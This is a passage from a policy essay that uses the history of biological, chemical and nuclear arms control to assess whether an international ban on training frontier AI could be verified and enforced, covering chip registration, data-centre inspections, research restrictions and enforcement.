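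The American government reviewed the weapons its army had, while the Soviet government bet on weapons that nobody could make yet. Leitenberg dates the Soviet decision to the end of 1971, about two years before Cohen and Boyer got bacteria to copy joined DNA. Both governments' assessments could have been reasonable, because they were judging different things. The Soviet effort produced results slowly. By 1990 its scientists had fully tested 13 germ weapons, but according to Leitenberg the stockpile still consisted of ordinary strains.

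The programme was enormous all the same. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, divided among three ministries and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation the government set up in 1974. At least seven or eight factories were ready to start making thousands of tons within a year of an order. The aircraft and bombs couldn't reach the American mainland outside Alaska, so he concludes the targets would have been in Europe and China.

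Soviet officials may also have believed that the Americans were cheating. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Moscow false information about American germ and chemical weapons. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its programme, and the White House found out about the deception only in 1971. The deception may have reinforced Soviet officials' existing belief, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' account of a book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas. But after interviewing Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg told Congress that he didn't think it had affected the decision. If Soviet leaders did believe that the Americans were cheating, inspections in the United States could have corrected them.

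### Downwind of Compound 19

In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak began in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The American government said publicly in 1980 that it suspected an accident at a weapons laboratory. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. Meselson, whom the CIA had consulted, found the Soviet explanation plausible for several years.

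After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson and his colleagues went to the city to find out. They published their results in "The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979" (*Science*, 1994). Using interviews with survivors and victims' families, they mapped where people had been in the daytime just before the outbreak. Most of the victims had been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from a military laboratory, Compound 19, to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cows had died in six villages farther along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. Bad meat wouldn't have made people ill in a straight line downwind of a laboratory, so they concluded that anthrax spores had escaped from it. They estimated that less than a gram of spores had leaked.

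The ban may have made this accident worse. Officials couldn't admit what had happened without admitting that they had broken the treaty, so they kept the cause from the doctors who were treating the victims, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. (Military laboratories with nothing illegal to hide can be secretive too.)

Other governments learned very little from the outbreak about how large the programme was. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described a programme ten times the size that British and American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to close it. Politburo documents show that Gorbachev knew about the programme, but he denied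 that it existed.

Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and promised to end it. That September, Russia agreed to let British and American experts visit its military laboratories, but talks on arranging the visits collapsed in 1996. Three main military laboratories were still closed to foreigners when Leitenberg testified in 2014, and under Vladimir Putin officials have gone back to saying that the Soviet programme was purely defensive. Soviet leaders had proposed a treaty against new weapons of mass destruction in 1975, but in 2012 Putin called for weapons based on "new physical principles", including genetic and geophysical ones.

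The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank that is sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington tends not to confront countries that break agreements, because it wants to protect negotiations. The quiet diplomacy of 1990 and 1991 fits this description. But Western leaders were also cautious because they needed Gorbachev's cooperation on German reunification and feared that hardliners would replace him.

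### How closely would inspectors have to look?

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of secret cheating can't fully explain why countries fail to limit their weapons. Countries can remove that fear by letting inspectors in, so something must make them reluctant to do it.

In their model, one state could arm in secret while another tries to detect it. The second state offers the first better terms in their other disputes for as long as it doesn't arm. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the first state will keep its promise if

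[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state notices an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the largest reward the other state can offer for compliance. G is how much better off a state would be if its cheating succeeded than if it were caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is a cheating state's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

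Suppose λ is 10 per cent, S is 10 and k is 1. These numbers are invented. If G is 20, both sides equal 1 even when nobody is watching, so the state has no reason to cheat. If G is 50, the right side rises to 4, and the other state has to notice secret work at least a third of the time to deter cheating.

A disagreement about what a weapon is worth can ruin a treaty. The National Security Council's staff thought germ weapons were worth very little to anybody, which would mean a ban hardly needed inspectors. But whether the Soviet Union kept its promise depended on how much its own leaders valued the weapons, and they evidently valued them far more than the staff did.

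The model may understate the problem. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state that cheats successfully will reveal its new weapon at once to use it in bargaining, but Soviet leaders never revealed theirs. A state that hides its success keeps receiving the reward for complying, so the other state has to watch it more closely than the formula implies.

Satellites and spies can sometimes provide enough information. When they can't, inspectors can raise τ, but they will also see things that have nothing to do with the treaty, such as the layout of a base or the weakness of an army. The inspecting state might use this information to attack or to arm more effectively. An agreement can therefore work only if the inspecting state needs no more access than its host can safely give. It won't work if, for example, inspectors need to catch a third of secret efforts but the host can only allow enough access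 to catch a quarter.

Coe and Vaynman tested this on three arms races that account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. In Iraq after the Gulf War, inspectors had to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that had concealed his weapons programmes. That office also guarded him, and the CIA, which was helping his opponents to overthrow him, had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. He obstructed the inspectors, which American officials took as a sign that he was hiding weapons. He had none and had suspended his programmes by 1996, but the United States invaded in 2003.

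Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed to limit battleships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could see them under construction. They never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft, so a treaty would have needed inspectors, and the British government didn't want them to discover how few military supplies it had.

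The negotiations over medium-range missiles in the 1980s are the most encouraging case. American negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, until their own government realised that it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its factories. They later devised a sensor for the gate of a single missile factory. It could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The treaty that the two sides signed in 1987 included similar inspections.

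These cases support the theory, though Coe and Vaynman chose them for variety rather than at random. Governments that refuse inspections may also cite security when their real reasons are different. The model treats each government as fixed, but Vaynman argues in a 2026 book, summarised in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, that changes of leader and social unrest can make agreements possible. The missile treaty fits that idea, since Gorbachev came to power between the failed talks and the successful ones.

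The theory explains why states fail to reach agreements better than it explains why they break them. It predicts that the Biological Weapons Convention wouldn't exist, because nobody could watch the Soviet Union closely enough. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it anyway because they had to give up almost nothing, since the United States had already abandoned its biological weapons and the Soviet Union didn't intend to abandon its own.

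The theory much better explains why a later attempt to add inspections to the germ-weapons ban failed. From 1995 negotiators worked on a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant laboratories and factories and accept visits to them. The United States rejected the 210-page draft in July 2001. Its negotiator complained that the inspections were unlikely to catch a cheat and would endanger American defence work and companies' trade secrets. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the draft gave inspectors too little access to detect cheating and too much to keep secrets safe. Six weeks later *The New York Times* revealed secret American research on defence against germ weapons, including a project in which the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. The government said that this was legal because its purpose was defensive, but inspectors might have questioned that claim.

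The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. In 2022 its members set up a working group that has been discussing verification, among other things, and in September 2025 Trump told the UN that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Russia is the only country that has made a formal complaint to the Security Council under the convention. In 2022 it accused the United States of running germ weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and the council rejected its request for an investigation.

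### Telling a weapon from a vaccine

Vaccine factories and germ weapon factories have much the same equipment. In "Dual Use Deception" (2023), Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe argue that two features of a technology determine how hard it is to control.

Two features of a technology affect how hard it is to control. The first is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. This depends on how similar the two look, whether people develop them in the same way, where they deploy them and how fast they can convert one into the other. When the uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to get close. The second feature is how widely armies and businesses use the technology. If they use it for nearly everything, inspectors who get close will also learn a lot about other weapons and products. Control should be hardest when the uses are hard to tell apart and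 the technology is widespread.

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons. They counted some technologies more than once because these had changed so much over time, which gave 29 cases.

| Can observers tell military from civilian uses? | How widely is it used? | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Narrowly | 2 (long-range missiles from 1970, early spacecraft) | The superpowers agreed on limits |
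| No | Narrowly | 6 (including nuclear and chemical technology) | Some agreements, either narrow or with intrusive inspections |
| Yes | Widely | 16 (including warships, aircraft and artillery) | Many agreements, with no inspections or limited ones |
| No | Widely | 5 (cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, later spacecraft) | No agreements except the Biological Weapons Convention |

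The last row is the important one, and Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to belong in it. Its best-documented case is anti-satellite weapons, which American and Soviet negotiators tried and failed to ban three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and the Soviet side wanted any ban to cover the American space shuttle. The Reagan administration told Congress that a full ban was impossible to verify, and that inspections would reveal too much about other American uses of space.

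Five cases aren't many, and in one of them, motor vehicles, nobody tried very hard to get a ban. Vaynman and Volpe also did their own grading of the technologies. They count the Biological Weapons Convention as support for their theory because its lack of verification left it weak. That's fair given Biopreparat, but the theory is hard to prove wrong if both missing treaties and weak ones count as evidence for it.

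The two theories also explain the same event differently. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded in limiting missiles in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit the missiles' move to underground silos. Space rockets still stood on launch pads, so anyone could tell the two apart. Vaynman co-wrote both papers, and both changes could have helped, but we can't tell from the history which mattered more.

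### Bans with inspectors

Makers of chemical weapons also use the same equipment as an ordinary industry, but the weapons have few military uses, so inspectors can look for them without learning much about the rest of an army. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, has permanent inspectors, and the chemical industry helped shape its rules to protect trade secrets. The inspectors verified the destruction of every stockpile that members declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023.

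Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention could verify only what governments declared. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed and destroyed. In April 2017 the Syrian air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun, according to UN and treaty investigators, and killed more than 80 people. Russia then used its veto to end the investigators' mandate. In September 2017 the inspectors certified that Russia had destroyed its own declared stocks. Six months later, according to the British government, Russian agents used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury.

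The usefulness of chemical weapons also mattered in Syria. Most members had little use for them against well-equipped armies, whose soldiers carry masks and protective suits, but President Bashar al-Assad was fighting rebels and civilians who had neither.

Nuclear inspections failed in Iraq because inspectors had too little access. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and before the Gulf War inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha to check the nuclear material it had declared. Iraqi scientists were working on a bomb in other buildings on the same site, which the inspectors had no right to enter. After the war revealed this, governments drew up an additional protocol in 1997 that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

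North Korea told inspectors that it had extracted a tiny amount of plutonium on a single occasion, but in 1992 they analysed samples from its laboratory and found that it must have done so more than once. Other governments responded with threats, then with an offer of fuel oil and reactors, and North Korea froze its plutonium production for some years. It left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In Coe and Vaynman's formula, τ was high enough, but nobody could take away enough from North Korea to deter it from cheating. It could already do terrible damage to Seoul with ordinary artillery, and its leaders seem to have thought that nuclear weapons would keep them in power.

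Vaynman and Volpe's argument helps explain why states accept nuclear inspections. A foreign inspector learns almost nothing about tanks or aircraft by visiting a power station. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets about nuclear technology, but they saw some benefit in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany wasn't building a bomb.

### Scientists who disagreed with the rules

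Research rules have the same weakness when a scientist values the forbidden work more than his colleagues do. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit on gene editing declared that it would be irresponsible to create edited babies until two conditions had been met: scientists had settled the questions of safety, and there was broad agreement in society that it was appropriate. (The *Statement on Superintelligence* has almost the same two conditions.)

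He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, went ahead anyway. He recruited couples in which the father had HIV, and edited their embryos to disable a gene the virus usually needs to enter cells. Twin girls were born in 2018 and a third child the next year. Most doctors thought the work pointless as well as dangerous, because clinics can already wash sperm to keep a father from passing on HIV. He believed he was helping families and would make history.

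The summit's statement wasn't a law, and the 2003 Chinese guidelines that prohibited what He Jiankui did carried no criminal penalty. He also took encouragement from a 2017 report by the US National Academies, which had accepted that clinical trials might be permissible one day under strict conditions. According to the court that later convicted him, he and his colleagues forged ethics documents. Several American scientists knew about his plans, and some urged him to stop, but nobody alerted the authorities in time. The public found out in November 2018 because a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* discovered records of the clinical trial online.

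The court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China has since made implanting edited embryos a crime. Nobody is known to have produced another edited baby. His punishment may be part of the reason, but the technique also remains unreliable. In 2025 at least two American companies began research that they hope will make it safe.

Scientists who study dangerous viruses have mostly obeyed the rules on their research and argued about what those rules cover. In 2011 two teams announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets through the air. In October 2014, after several accidents with other germs in its own laboratories, the American government paused funding for some work of this kind. The pause applied to projects that officials could "reasonably" expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more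 able to spread among mammals through the air. The National Institutes of Health found 21 such projects and later exempted 10 of them.

People still argue about one grant. In 2016 NIH officials asked whether the pause covered work by EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, and its partners at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, who were combining parts of different bat coronaviruses. EcoHealth said that it didn't, because nobody had shown that the original viruses infected people. The officials agreed, on condition that the scientists stop and report it if a new virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. One did grow better in mice. In 2021 NIH said that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly, while EcoHealth insisted that it had reported the result. NIH also said that these viruses were too different from the one that causes Covid-19 to have been its source. The dispute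 could arise without anyone lying, because the rule depended on a prediction about an experiment, and people who thought the work valuable and safe predicted harmless results.

In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with expert reviews of individual projects, and only a handful reached the reviewers in the first few years. On 5 May 2025 Trump again suspended funding for dangerous pathogen research and asked for a new policy within 120 days. NIH suspended dozens of studies in the meantime. The policy appeared in July 2026, more than ten months late, and also bars funding for mirror organisms. Its test of "substantial risk" still depends on a prediction, so the argument about scope is likely to continue.

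### What counts as success?

A ban may be worth having even if some countries break it. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since the United States also protected its allies and put heavy pressure on some of them. Still, several countries that could have built a bomb gave up the idea and let inspectors confirm it. Iraq and North Korea broke the treaty, but it has probably done a great deal to limit the number of countries with the bomb.

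The Biological Weapons Convention did much less. It didn't stop the largest germ weapons programme in history, and it may have given Soviet officials some confidence that only they would have modern germ weapons. But hardly any of the Soviet expertise or material seems to have spread to other countries, according to Leitenberg, and no state is confirmed to have used germ weapons on a large scale in war since 1972. It is hard to tell how much of that is due to the treaty and how much to the weapons' own faults, which the National Security Council's staff identified in 1969. The Americans lost little when the Soviet Union cheated, because they were right that they didn't need the weapons, but a state that gave up something valuable under a treaty without inspections could lose far more if others cheated.

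Secret violations also make the record misleading. Suppose ten states cheat on each of two treaties. Inspectors expose eight of them under the first treaty, while the second has no inspectors and a defector exposes only one. The second treaty will look much more successful, even though just as many states cheated. Outsiders knew only a fraction of what Biopreparat was doing until Pasechnik defected in 1989, and they might know little more today if he hadn't. The clean records of ENMOD and the blinding-laser protocol deserve some suspicion for the same reason, since neither has routine inspections. Outsiders could easily have missed secret research, although an army would have found it hard to hide changing a country's climate or blinding hundreds of soldiers.

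## Could a ban on advanced AI be checked and enforced?

A ban on training the largest AI systems would at first be easier to check than the ban on germ weapons. Soviet germ factories could pass for vaccine plants. Training at this scale is harder to disguise, because it takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a small city. That will remain true only while powerful AI needs so much machinery.

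The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues tries to use this advantage by capping new training runs at 10²⁴ operations. To enforce the cap, governments would have to find the world's AI chips, check what they were being used for, stop researchers from making the cap obsolete, and deal with anyone who broke the treaty.

### Finding the chips

Each government would have 120 days to locate every cluster of chips above the draft's limit of 16 H100s, put it in a declared site and register it. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Smaller owners would send their chips to a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Moving chips between sites would require 14 days' notice and international approval.

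The largest AI data centres are very easy to spot from space. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly because their cooling equipment looks unlike anything on an ordinary building. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, put Colossus 2, the biggest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts in September 2026, nearly a hundred times that threshold.

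Smaller clusters are harder to find, but they also take longer to do anything forbidden. The table uses estimates from Scher and colleagues.

| Cluster size (H100s) | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations at full speed | How hard it is to find | When governments should have registered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easy | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | About 28 hours | Probably fairly easy | Day 1 |
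| 1,000 | About 12 days | Unclear | Day 10 |
| 100 | About 4 months | Starting to get difficult | Day 100 |
| 16 | About 2 years | Difficult | Year 2 |

The last row doesn't fit the draft's own deadline of 120 days. The timetable is probably the more realistic of the two.

For smaller sites, governments would depend more on sales records, inspections and informants than on satellites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI used public records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but identified the buildings that held only 15 per cent. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, and a government that could demand documents would do much better.

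A register would still have to be almost complete. If it missed 1 per cent of those 20.2 million chips, about 200,000 would be unaccounted for. Those chips could pass the treaty's ceiling in under an hour and a half if they worked together at the speed of H100s. A single site that large would be conspicuous, but Scher and colleagues are right to worry more about the number of missing chips than the percentage.

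New chips are easier to track than old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the special memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The draft would have inspectors track each AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and would halt production at any factory they couldn't monitor. China is building its own supply chain, so tracking will probably get harder.

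Koopmanschap and Barten work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival. They concluded that monitoring declared sites and tracking new chips could keep working even if dangerous AI came to need much less compute, but that searching for already hidden chips would be the first check to fail. They considered only whether each check was technically possible and left out the graphics chips in ordinary computers, so the system might fail earlier in practice than they suggest.

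The record of American export controls is not encouraging. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, yet Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s there. Such a wide range suggests that nobody really knows how many. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At about $30,000 each, that is around 5,000 chips, or 5 per cent of the low end of the estimate.

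A treaty would have a large advantage over export controls, because China's government would help find the chips. Enforcing export controls could also serve as a trial for enforcing a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checks such as inspecting data centres by video, comparing a buyer's declared use of its chips with its line of business, and auditing how much capacity cloud companies supply to each customer. If officials can't make these checks work for exports, they are unlikely to manage a worldwide register.

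### What are the chips doing?

The draft would let people keep using existing AI models, which run on the same chips that developers use for training, so inspectors would have to tell use from training. They would work on site with tamper-proof cameras and instruments that measure power use and network traffic. The operator would declare each job, and inspectors would rerun some of them to check that the results matched. If inspectors still weren't satisfied, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

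Chips exchange far more data during training than when answering users' questions. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) therefore suggest grouping chips in clusters (of 128, for example), with fast connections inside each cluster and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to and from users, but not the data that clusters would have to exchange to train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables without reading anyone's code. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

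Inspectors could also account for a site's total computing time. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. At half of full speed, a forbidden training run of 10²⁴ operations would take about 556,000 chip-hours, or just under 8 per cent of the month's total. To rule it out, inspectors would have to account for more than 92 per cent of the chips' time. Over a year, the same run would take about 0.6 per cent of the total, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent.

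In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examined how such methods might be combined. Most of them work at the RAND Corporation, and none work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which produced the draft treaty. They interviewed 18 experts and described six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations by itself.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
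|---|---|---|
| Features built into chips | Each chip records its own activity for confidential analysis | Countries must trust the manufacturer, and may have to replace older chips |
| Devices on network cables | They compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | They help estimate whether declared jobs add up to the site's total activity | Countries probably need separate computers that both sides trust |
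| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | The staff who know may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Several imperfect layers can be much better than one. If each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, independently of the others, all six would miss only 1 violation in 64. The last three need no new technology, so governments could set them up quickly, and on their own they would miss 1 in 8.

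These figures are optimistic, because the human layers aren't fully independent. A small group of loyal employees who never talked could defeat all three. Even a large group can keep a secret for years, as Biopreparat did, with thousands of employees, for fifteen years before Pasechnik defected. Baker and colleagues also think that violators could probably evade the first three layers until engineers make substantial progress on them. Their paper is an early draft without formal peer review, and it covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months.

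Engineers are working on some of the missing technology. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record everything that enters or leaves a declared cluster, even if neither side trusts the other's processors. It doesn't cover undeclared clusters. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart wrote that most verification approaches needed years of research, but that physical access for inspectors could often replace technology. They thought verification would probably be feasible if governments wanted it enough. Those governments would have to accept foreign inspectors in their data centres for years.

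### Ideas leave fewer traces

Researchers usually test ideas for improving AI in small experiments first. Peter Barnett, a co-author of the draft treaty, examined the innovations behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers came up with about half of them using less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. The draft would let anyone own twice that capacity without registering it.

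In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) reports Barnett's finding and calls clusters of that size effectively undetectable. He knows of no method that could reliably find them all. This is a serious problem for the draft, which would ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train.

Developers say, though, that many ideas that do well in small tests fail in large models, and some of the most important innovations have different effects at different scales. A secret researcher could therefore have plenty of ideas but little way of knowing which ones worked. Testing them at a larger scale would take more chips. Using them on a declared site would be risky because, under the draft, any training run above 10²² operations could use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors would review the code for anything new.

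Scher describes 28 measures for checking that nobody is doing forbidden research, although he says five of them aren't really verification. He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would be the best way to detect secret projects. He suggests offering whistleblowers asylum for their families, and rewards like those of the US securities regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

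For companies that governments already know about, Scher prefers software that would read their code and flag forbidden work without showing trade secrets to an inspector. Inspectors would need to be sure the company ran the software every time and hadn't found a way to fool it. He also proposes permanent auditors, like the inspectors the US nuclear regulator has kept at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. He lists lie detectors too, though he admits scientists haven't shown they are reliable for screening people.

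Enforcers would have fairly few people to watch. Scher thinks thousands, or perhaps tens of thousands, have the skills to advance the most capable systems. Most would probably obey a law, and investors would be reluctant to fund illegal research. He guesses informally that effort on this research would fall to 1 to 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls that figure speculative.

He worries most about secret data centres, especially if AI becomes able to do the research itself. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any scientists, so it would have far fewer potential whistleblowers. Governments could monitor AI systems more intrusively than they could monitor people, without violating anyone's privacy, but only on chips they knew about.

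Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify restrictions on research, and says there are reasons for both optimism and pessimism. He helped write a treaty that depends on these restrictions, so his doubts carry more weight than an opponent's would. He also warns that governments could use the same measures for political repression. A programme of interviewing scientists, monitoring their jobs and reading their work would be dangerous under a government that already persecutes its critics, and the treaty would need at least one such government to take part.

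### How quickly would a limit go out of date?

Research matters so much because better methods let developers achieve more under the same compute ceiling. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a training run at the ceiling achieves as much as a run gᵗ times larger would have achieved at the start. After four years, gᵗ is 81 if g is 3 and 1,296 if g is 6.

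Scher and colleagues take their figure of a threefold efficiency gain a year from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. The study estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months, which is equivalent to a gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times a year. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed about fourfold a year in January 2025. A sixfold gain a year is a little above the top of the study's range, but it might be realistic if AI speeds up research.

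| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective training allowed after four years, compared with the start | Ceiling needed to cancel out the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | About 10 times | About 10²³ |
| 3 times | 81 times | About 1.2 × 10²² |
| 5.3 times | About 780 times | About 1.3 × 10²¹ |
| 6 times | 1,296 times | About 7.7 × 10²⁰ |

If training efficiency triples each year, the largest legal run after four years would be equivalent to about 8 × 10²⁵ operations today, eight times the threshold for the American bill's pause. The obvious remedy is to keep lowering the limit. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could lower it immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China approved it.

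Governments would also have to lower the limit on unregistered clusters, because each chip could do more. If the amount each chip could do tripled every year, a limit equivalent to 16 H100s would have to fall below a single chip after about two and a half years. Inspectors would then have to look for individual chips, and eventually ordinary computers would be powerful enough to help build advanced AI. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

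They propose slowing the improvement by restricting research. Suppose progress is proportional to research effort, and effort falls to 10 per cent, the top of Scher's guess. A threefold annual gain would become a gain of about 12 per cent. After four years the ceiling would allow about 1.6 times as much effective training instead of 81 times, and it would take forty years to reach 81. Even if the original gain had been sixfold a year, the ceiling would allow only about twice as much effective training after four years.

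Progress may not slow this predictably. The remaining 10 per cent might include some of the best researchers, or AI systems that can work day and night. Improvements also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. A completely different approach to AI might need so few chips that the ceiling would hardly matter.

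Over a decade, the seemingly objective ceiling on computing operations would depend on restrictions on research, the part of the treaty that inspectors could check least well. Without those restrictions, the ceiling would delay advanced AI by a few years at most.

### Seeing enough without seeing too much

The history of arms control suggests that a ban is hard to agree on when inspectors would learn too many secrets or couldn't tell forbidden uses of a technology from permitted ones. AI seems to have both problems, as Vaynman and Volpe expect. For example, the same data centre might serve a bank, a hospital and an army.

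Under the draft, a developer would have to submit all its code and let officials see its data before a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The inspectors couldn't take data away, but they could remember what they read. A Chinese laboratory would have good reason to fear that American inspectors would pass on its methods, and American companies would worry just as much about Chinese inspectors.

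Military and intelligence agencies would object most strongly. The draft allows for less physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites, but a government would be most likely to run a secret project at those sites. Scher and colleagues recognise that other countries might resent the special treatment.

Inspectors need less access if the rules are cruder. They can use a power meter to confirm that a chip is off without learning anything about its owner's business. Checking a limit on cable speed reveals a little more, and rerunning a company's code reveals a lot. Governments could protect their secrets by banning more uses of the chips, but they would lose the chips' useful work. Probably only a government that was already very frightened of superintelligence would accept a rule that chips must be switched off.

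AI chips are easier to monitor than the data centres that use them. They have far more high-speed memory than phone chips, so an inspector can easily tell the two apart. In the 1980s, missile inspectors checked what left a factory instead of going inside. Inspectors could do something similar at a chip factory, but they would then have to track the chips for years.

### What would happen to a violator?

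A country that suspected another of cheating would first ask it for an explanation. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to respond. If the answer wasn't good enough, the treaty's executive council could order a short-notice inspection, and the accused country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours.

The council's first members would be the United States and China, and it could order these inspections only by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. This rule also seems to apply to a finding that a country has broken the treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention had the same weakness, because it left the Soviet Union with a veto. Blocking an inspection would itself be suspicious, and the draft gives both countries permanent inspectors at declared sites. But those inspectors would not cover suspected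 secret sites, which are the ones a country would want to inspect at short notice.

The two countries together could do much more against anyone else. The draft allows sanctions and, as a last resort, lets members sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb data centres. Members could also use these measures against countries that had never joined. Members would promise not to retaliate, and any attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop. A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its large chip clusters first, and members could still attack it later if it tried to build superintelligence.

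Scher and colleagues cite several precedents, including the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, but all the attacks they cite were on countries without nuclear weapons. An American president is unlikely to accept a Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Texas, even if a treaty classed it as a protective measure, and China's leaders would feel the same about an American strike. Enforcement between the two countries would depend instead on each believing that the other would resume its own AI work if the treaty collapsed.

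Another of their precedents is the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, which was meant to reduce Saddam Hussein's ability to make weapons of mass destruction. He had already suspended his weapons programmes. Governments could make the same mistake about AI, and the dispute over feasibility makes it more likely. The draft presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A government that shared LeCun's doubts might exceed those limits only to train a better translation program, and under the treaty another government that feared superintelligence could treat this as grounds for an attack.

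If a country broke the treaty openly, a site with 100,000 H100s could pass the ceiling before other countries had time to respond. A training run a thousand times larger than the ceiling would take the same site at least four months, which should be enough time. Destroying all AI chips would give much more warning, since a violator would first have to rebuild a chip industry. Scher and colleagues decided against this so that people could keep the benefits of existing AI.

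### The North Korean objection

In the House of Lords debate of January 2026, Lord Tarassenko argued that a moratorium would be unenforceable, and Lord Markham made a comparison with North Korea. The comparison is natural because North Korea joined a treaty against nuclear weapons, then left it and built them.

Advocates of a ban can answer that North Korea had its own uranium and reactor but has no factory that can make advanced AI chips. It would have to buy or smuggle thousands of them from an industry that a handful of companies dominate. A site with 10,000 H100 chips would probably be visible from space. North Korea would also need researchers with rare skills.

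That is a good answer for now, though smugglers have probably taken at least ten times that many chips into China. The answer gets weaker as algorithms improve. If a few hundred chips were enough to build superintelligence, North Korea could probably build it without anyone noticing. Even if other countries did notice, its artillery and nuclear weapons would make them reluctant to attack.

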